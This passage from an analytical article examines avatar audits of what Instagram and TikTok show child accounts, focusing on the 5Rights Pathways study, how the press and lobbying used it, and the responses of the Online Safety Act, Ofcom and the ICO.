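Saffari and Pierri used more accounts, but their labels are less reliable. Agreement between the model and native speakers on 300 test videos was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most usefully, they separated material that TikTok bans for everyone from material it allows only for adults. In Sweden, adult-only material made up 8.6% of what the 13-year-olds' accounts were shown while scrolling and 24.5% of what the 40-year-olds' were shown. In Italy the figures were 17.2% and 26.7%. So in those two countries at least, TikTok's feed now seems to adjust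 somewhat for age. Banned material did not decline for minors in the same way, and the Swedish 13-year-olds' accounts were shown the most of it, at 15.1%.

Searching removed much of the advantage. When Saffari and Pierri searched for harm-related terms, between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful, and the 13-year-olds' accounts received nearly as much adult-only content as the adults' did. Afterwards, the feed returned to roughly its earlier state. Saffari and Pierri conclude that search, rather than the recommender system, is the main route to harmful content in their audit, which appears to vindicate Facebook.

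Both audits measure what a platform shows a child it knows little about, while *Pathways* examined what happens once a child has shown an interest. Saffari and Pierri's software moved on from each video after a second or less, so TikTok had almost no viewing time to learn from. Eltaher and colleagues gave every video the same 20 seconds, which reveals no preference either. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), an earlier paper by a team that included Pierri, tested both active and passive accounts. According to Saffari and Pierri's summary, it found that TikTok's enforcement did not meaningfully shield under-18s.

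### From an avatar's feed to harm

Even a perfect audit would establish only what a platform shows an account. Real children have friends, moods and several interests at once. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, the researchers gave each account a single interest, and they concede that the results may not fully capture what happens to real adolescents. Saffari and Pierri treat their figures as an upper bound on what TikTok can show, not an estimate of what users see.

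Researchers have to ask children or record their screens to learn what they actually encounter. Eltaher and colleagues cite a survey by the Children's Commissioner for England in which nearly 45% of 8- to 17-year-olds had come across harmful content on social media. No set of avatars could provide evidence of exposure on that scale, but a survey answer rarely shows whether the child searched for the post, a friend sent it or the platform recommended it.

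Revealing Reality concluded from the Ofcom trial that avatars can identify hazards but cannot determine whether they hurt anyone, because that also depends on the child and on the rest of the child's life. The colour codes could therefore overstate or understate harm. An amber video might not affect a child, while a long run of green ones on the same theme might do some damage that would not show up in the rating of any single video. Instagram showed Ciara the kind of posts that Carrie remembers from before and during her eating disorder, but Ciara's feed cannot show how those posts affected Carrie. Finding out how such posts affect children in general would mean following many children over time and recording both their feeds and their health. Researchers would then have the same duty to step in that led Revealing Reality to use avatars.

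## Press coverage and use in lobbying

5Rights launched *Pathways* in July 2021, about six weeks before the Age Appropriate Design Code came into force. 5Rights said that Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, and the MP Maria Miller spoke at the online event. The press release included supporting statements from de Souza and from Ian Russell, who set up the Molly Rose Foundation after his daughter Molly, who had viewed suicide and self-harm posts, took her own life.

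The Press Association's story on the study, which LBC published on 21 July, opened by reporting that child accounts were "directly targeted" with graphic content within as little as 24 hours. The Guardian's story, reprinted by The Irish Times, led with Instagram pushing weight-loss posts at teenage girls and explained how the researchers had produced the result, including the single like and single follow they used. The Guardian chose the better finding, since those posts are the study's clearest example of harmful recommendations. However, it generalized about "teenage girls" from accounts that all copied one girl, Carrie.

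The Press Association also wrongly described de Souza as a joint author of the study, when she had only commented on it. She said that children cannot get pornography offline and should not be able to get it online. Russell said the study showed "algorithmic amplification" connecting children to harmful content, sometimes with tragic consequences. He was speaking from terrible experience, but the study's examples of suicide posts came from searches.

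### The 24-hour claim

The Press Association took its opening from the release, in which 5Rights Foundation wrote that services were allowing children to be targeted with "a stream of harmful content" within 24 hours of creating an account. The study's avatar chapter does not contain the 24-hour figure, though strangers did contact many avatars within hours. In the executive summary, 5Rights Foundation wrote that many of the children in the study had received sexual content from adults within hours of being online. In the release, it made this claim about the avatars instead.

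The annex allows a more direct check. The table below dates each kind of material using Revealing Reality's published timetable for Jordan, with registration on day 1. Other avatars went through the same phases, though their exact dates may have differed.

| Material | How it reached an avatar | Earliest day on Jordan's timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised pictures | Explore page, then posts from followed accounts | Day 3 for one naked model, day 7 in quantity |
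| Links to paid pornography | Messages from strangers | Day 5 |
| Diet and weight-loss posts | Explore page, after the researchers began acting on the child's interests | Day 14 |
| Eating-disorder, self-harm and suicide posts | Searches | Day 17 |

The claim does not fit either of the first two days. On day 2, Jordan's explore page was still mostly landscapes and city views, and the top post was a video of a girl skipping in a sports bra.

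The charity could fairly reply that a real child starts following people within minutes of joining, so the three idle days at the start are an artefact of the test. Counted from when the researchers copied the follow list, the claim holds for one kind of material, because Justin received three links to paid pornography a day later. But strangers sent those links, and three messages are too few to call a stream. The diet posts and the search results came well over a week after the follow list was copied, however the days are counted.

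5Rights also named Facebook alongside Instagram and TikTok in the release, and the Press Association repeated all three names. The company Facebook owned Instagram, but the researchers opened no accounts on the Facebook service itself. Facebook appears in the study's list of services, and some children mentioned using it, but neither fact supports a claim about what Facebook shows a new user. In August 2026, the charity's web page for the study still carried both the 24-hour claim and the reference to Facebook. 5Rights writes there that the services themselves "directly target" children, a stronger claim than in the release, where it said the services allowed the targeting.

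### The eleven recommendations

The charity attached 11 recommendations to the study, eight of them for the Online Safety Bill. It addressed the other three to the government for immediate action, because it expected the Bill to take another three or four years to make any difference to children.

For the Bill, 5Rights Foundation asked for:

1. an overarching duty of care towards children
2. a mandatory safety-by-design framework, written and enforced by Ofcom
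3. the same rules for small services as for large ones
4. minimum standards for assessing risks to children, with risky features switched off until the company has dealt with them
5. a definition of harm that covers a product's design as well as its content
6. age checks for pornography, and a ban on recommending it to under-18s
7. a binding code of practice on child safety
8. personal liability for company directors

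For immediate action, it asked for:

9. minimum standards for age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age
10. an early start by Ofcom on the child safety code, so that it would be ready when the Bill became law
11. government support for the ICO in enforcing the Age Appropriate Design Code

5Rights wrote that these recommendations related "specifically and only" to the issues in the study, but some go further than anything the researchers tested. The argument about small services relies on a footnote about Clapper, a little-known video app, although every avatar was on one of two very large platforms. The case for directors' liability mentions end-to-end encryption, which the researchers could not examine using the avatars. These may still be good policies, but they needed other evidence.

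### Four demands and the Online Safety Act

The Bill became law in October 2023. The charity had complained that the draft's list of duties did "not add up to a 'duty of care'", but Parliament kept the list. The relevant part of the Act is headed "duties of care", in the plural, and sets out separate duties, such as assessing risks and protecting children from specified kinds of content. A general duty would make a company answerable for unlisted dangers as well.

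The Act can cover some new dangers through a category called non-designated content. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025) explains that this category covers content that the Act does not list but that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom has so far identified two kinds: posts that shame people's bodies and posts that promote depression or despair.

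5Rights got the wording it wanted on safety by design, but only some of the mechanisms. Section 1 of the Act states that the duties seek to make services "safe by design" and to give children more protection than adults. However, the Act does not create the kind of separate framework the charity wanted. Instead, Ofcom recommends particular measures in codes of practice, and a company may meet its duties in another way if it can show that its approach works.

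The demand for age checks on pornography came closest to being met in full. The draft Bill used the word "pornography" once, to repeal a 2017 age-check law that no government had brought into force. The final Act requires publishers of pornography, and platforms that let users post it, to use highly effective age checks. Platforms that ban pornography for all users, as Instagram does, must still run proportionate systems to keep it away from children, but the Act does not require them to check ages for that purpose.

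Kidron had pressed for age checks before *Pathways* came out, with a private member's bill on minimum standards for age assurance, but the bill did not become law. *Children* (2022), Parallel Parliament's copy of the Lords record, shows that in February 2022 she welcomed an announcement that the Online Safety Bill would include statutory guidance on age assurance that protects privacy. This gave her part of what recommendation 9 asked for, though through the Bill rather than ahead of it.

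Directors' liability ended as a compromise. The draft allowed senior managers to be prosecuted over failures to give Ofcom information, while the charity wanted liability for breaches of every duty relating to children. In January 2023, a rebellion by Conservative backbenchers made ministers go further. The Act makes it a crime for a company to disobey an Ofcom order to correct certain failures to protect children, and officers who consented to the offence, connived in it or caused it by neglect can also be prosecuted. A company's breach of a child safety duty does not by itself make its directors criminally liable, because Ofcom must first issue an order and the company must disobey it.

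None of this shows that *Pathways* changed the law. Parliament had already legislated once for age checks, and the backbenchers had their own reasons for pursuing directors. In October 2021, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen also gave campaigners evidence from inside the company, which the study's avatars could not provide. The study was one of many pieces of evidence used in a long campaign, and its recommendations may overlap with the Act because the charity asked for things that many others also wanted.

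### What 5Rights told Ofcom, and what Ofcom used

The evidence of the study's use is much firmer for the period after the Bill's main debates. In 2023, Ofcom asked for evidence on which features spread content quickly, to help it decide which services should carry the heaviest duties. 5Rights cited *Pathways* throughout its answer and accurately reported the messages strangers sent to the avatars.

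5Rights was less careful about recommendations. Under a heading on recommendation systems, it described a search for "#skinny", which it attributed to Ciara, aged 15. The search came from Clara's account, and Ciara was registered as 17. 5Rights also told Ofcom that Instagram had "recommended" images of self-harm injuries to Laura's avatar, although by its own description the researchers had searched for "suicide". Facebook had objected to the same blurring of searches and recommendations two years earlier. 5Rights also introduced the messages as something that had happened to "children". Its summary was a less accurate account of the experiment than the study itself.

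Ofcom seems to have gone to the study. Its Register of Risks, published in April 2025, sets out the evidence that companies should consider when they assess the dangers of their services to children, drawing on about 550 outside sources as well as Ofcom's own research. In the section on eating disorders, Ofcom cites *Pathways* for a 14-year-old who used separate accounts to hide her searches from friends and family, and again for the way children who engage with weight-loss posts can end up in groups that encourage extreme dieting. Both points match Carrie's interview, not the avatar tests. (The study mentions one extra account, hidden from friends. Ofcom added the family.)

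This was a sensible use of the material, because Carrie could describe moving from Instagram to WhatsApp groups, which an avatar forbidden to talk to anyone could not have done. In the same passage, Ofcom cited a different avatar study for evidence on recommendations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had registered TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds in four countries. It found that accounts with usernames suggesting worries about body image were recommended more eating-disorder and self-harm content. Ofcom said in a footnote that it had considered that study's limitations.

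Abroad, the study's method has had a clearer influence than its findings, and the Mexican study is the main example. In 2022 California passed an Age Appropriate Design Code modelled on the British one. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights welcomes ICO action to enforce children’s data protection* gave much of the credit for this to companies in the UK, which had shown that they could comply.

### Ofcom's rules on recommendations

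The child safety duties took effect on 25 July 2025, four years after the launch and so at the far end of the charity's forecast. Ofcom's codes ask services whose recommender systems pose a medium or high risk to children to do two main things:

- They should keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommended feeds.
- They should make other harmful material, such as violent or bullying posts, less prominent there.

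Ofcom also expects larger risky services to let children say they do not want to see more of something. It has not tried to abolish recommendations. Ofcom argues in the Register that recommender systems help people find things that interest them, and that the law should get companies to put safeguards around these systems.

Under these rules, the suicide, self-harm and pro-anorexia posts in the 2020 recordings would fall into the most serious category, but the researchers had found those by searching. The diet posts that Instagram recommended to Ciara are much harder to classify. Ofcom's eating-disorder category covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder, and Ofcom stresses that it does not cover everything on the subject. A before-and-after picture from a weight-loss account might not qualify, and it would count as body shaming only if it stigmatised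 somebody.

The Act recognises cumulative harm, including harm from content that an algorithm shows a child repeatedly. But the repeated content must already be of a harmful kind, or the child must see it in combination with content that is. The Act may therefore not cover a feed made up entirely of ordinary diet tips, or most of the swimwear models shown to Jordan. The rules apply more clearly to what the avatars found by searching than to much of what Instagram chose for them.

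5Rights anticipated this problem. Its fifth recommendation was for a definition of harm that included design. In its *Online safety and online harms inquiry response*, written for a Commons sub-committee, 5Rights asked for every reference to harmful content in the Bill to be changed to "content and activity" or simply "harm". Section 1 now includes the phrase "content and activity", but the detailed duties to children are still about content.

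The charity has also criticised Ofcom's wider approach. In *Ofcom* (2023), its response to draft rules on illegal content, it welcomed the regulator's speed but judged that the proposals "fall far short" of what the Act had promised. The response is dated February 2023, which must be a slip, since the Act was already law when the charity wrote it. *Revealing Reality* (2025), a report on new research that the Molly Rose Foundation commissioned from the agency that had run the avatars, attacked Ofcom's implementation as "deeply unambitious".

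The first figures since the duties began give the critics some support. In a 2026 Ofcom study, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing at least one kind of harmful content within four weeks, most often on TikTok, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. In January 2025, before the duties applied, Ofcom found 59% among 13- to 17-year-olds. The age groups differ, so the two numbers do not show that things got worse, but they make it hard to argue that the new rules quickly solved the problem.

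### The complaint to the data regulator

Data protection law offers another way to deal with Ciara's diet posts. The Age Appropriate Design Code applies to a feed built from a child's likes because the feed uses the child's data, even if no single post breaks a rule. 5Rights tried this approach within weeks of the code coming into force. Kidron wrote to Elizabeth Denham, then head of the ICO, on 8 October 2021, and Denham replied on 17 November, according to VPNOverview.

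Kidron's letter is based on separate work from *Pathways*. In 5Rights Foundation's *Systemic breaches of the Age Appropriate Design Code*, she explained that the charity had tested products and services in July and August 2021, and neither the letter nor its summary of the findings mentions the earlier study. The tests covered a much wider range of products, including games, app stores and internet-connected devices. The charity listed 12 kinds of apparent breach, among them weak age checks, low default privacy settings and excessive sharing of data with other companies. Only one, the use of data in ways that recommend harmful material to children or suggest adult strangers as friends, closely resembles the findings of *Pathways*. Kidron asked the ICO to investigate the pattern and tell the whole industry what it expected, rather than complaining about an individual company.

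Denham answered that the ICO was contacting companies in social media, gaming and streaming to check whether they complied, and expected to move to "next steps in spring 2022". Decision Marketing's *ICO says it has ‘limited resources’ to enforce kids code* put the number of organisations at almost 50, while IAPP's *ICO questions tech companies on app age ratings* gave 40. According to Warwick's *Apple questioned over app age ratings in the UK*, Denham also told Kidron that the concerns raised in the letter had led the ICO to ask Apple and Google whether data risks affected the age ratings in their app stores.

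Denham also warned that the ICO had limited resources and would start with the cases of greatest potential harm. The trade press took this to mean that enforcement was years away, and pointed out that the regulator had a budget of more than £50 million and nearly 800 staff. Kidron instead took the reply as a promise. 5Rights Foundation published a statement in which she said she was delighted that the ICO would act in the spring, and raised the possibility of formal complaints against companies that ignored the warning.

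By September 2022, the ICO had open investigations into four companies and was considering action against TikTok. *5Rights calls for robust enforcement to protect children’s data*, 5Rights Foundation's later response to the ICO's plans for 2024 and 2025, objected among other things that the regulator would not name the companies it had sent notices to for poor compliance.

Those plans finally focused on recommendations. In August 2024, the ICO asked for evidence on how recommender systems use children's personal information, and it published its conclusions in March 2025 (ICO, 2025). On the same day, it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to decide what to show them.
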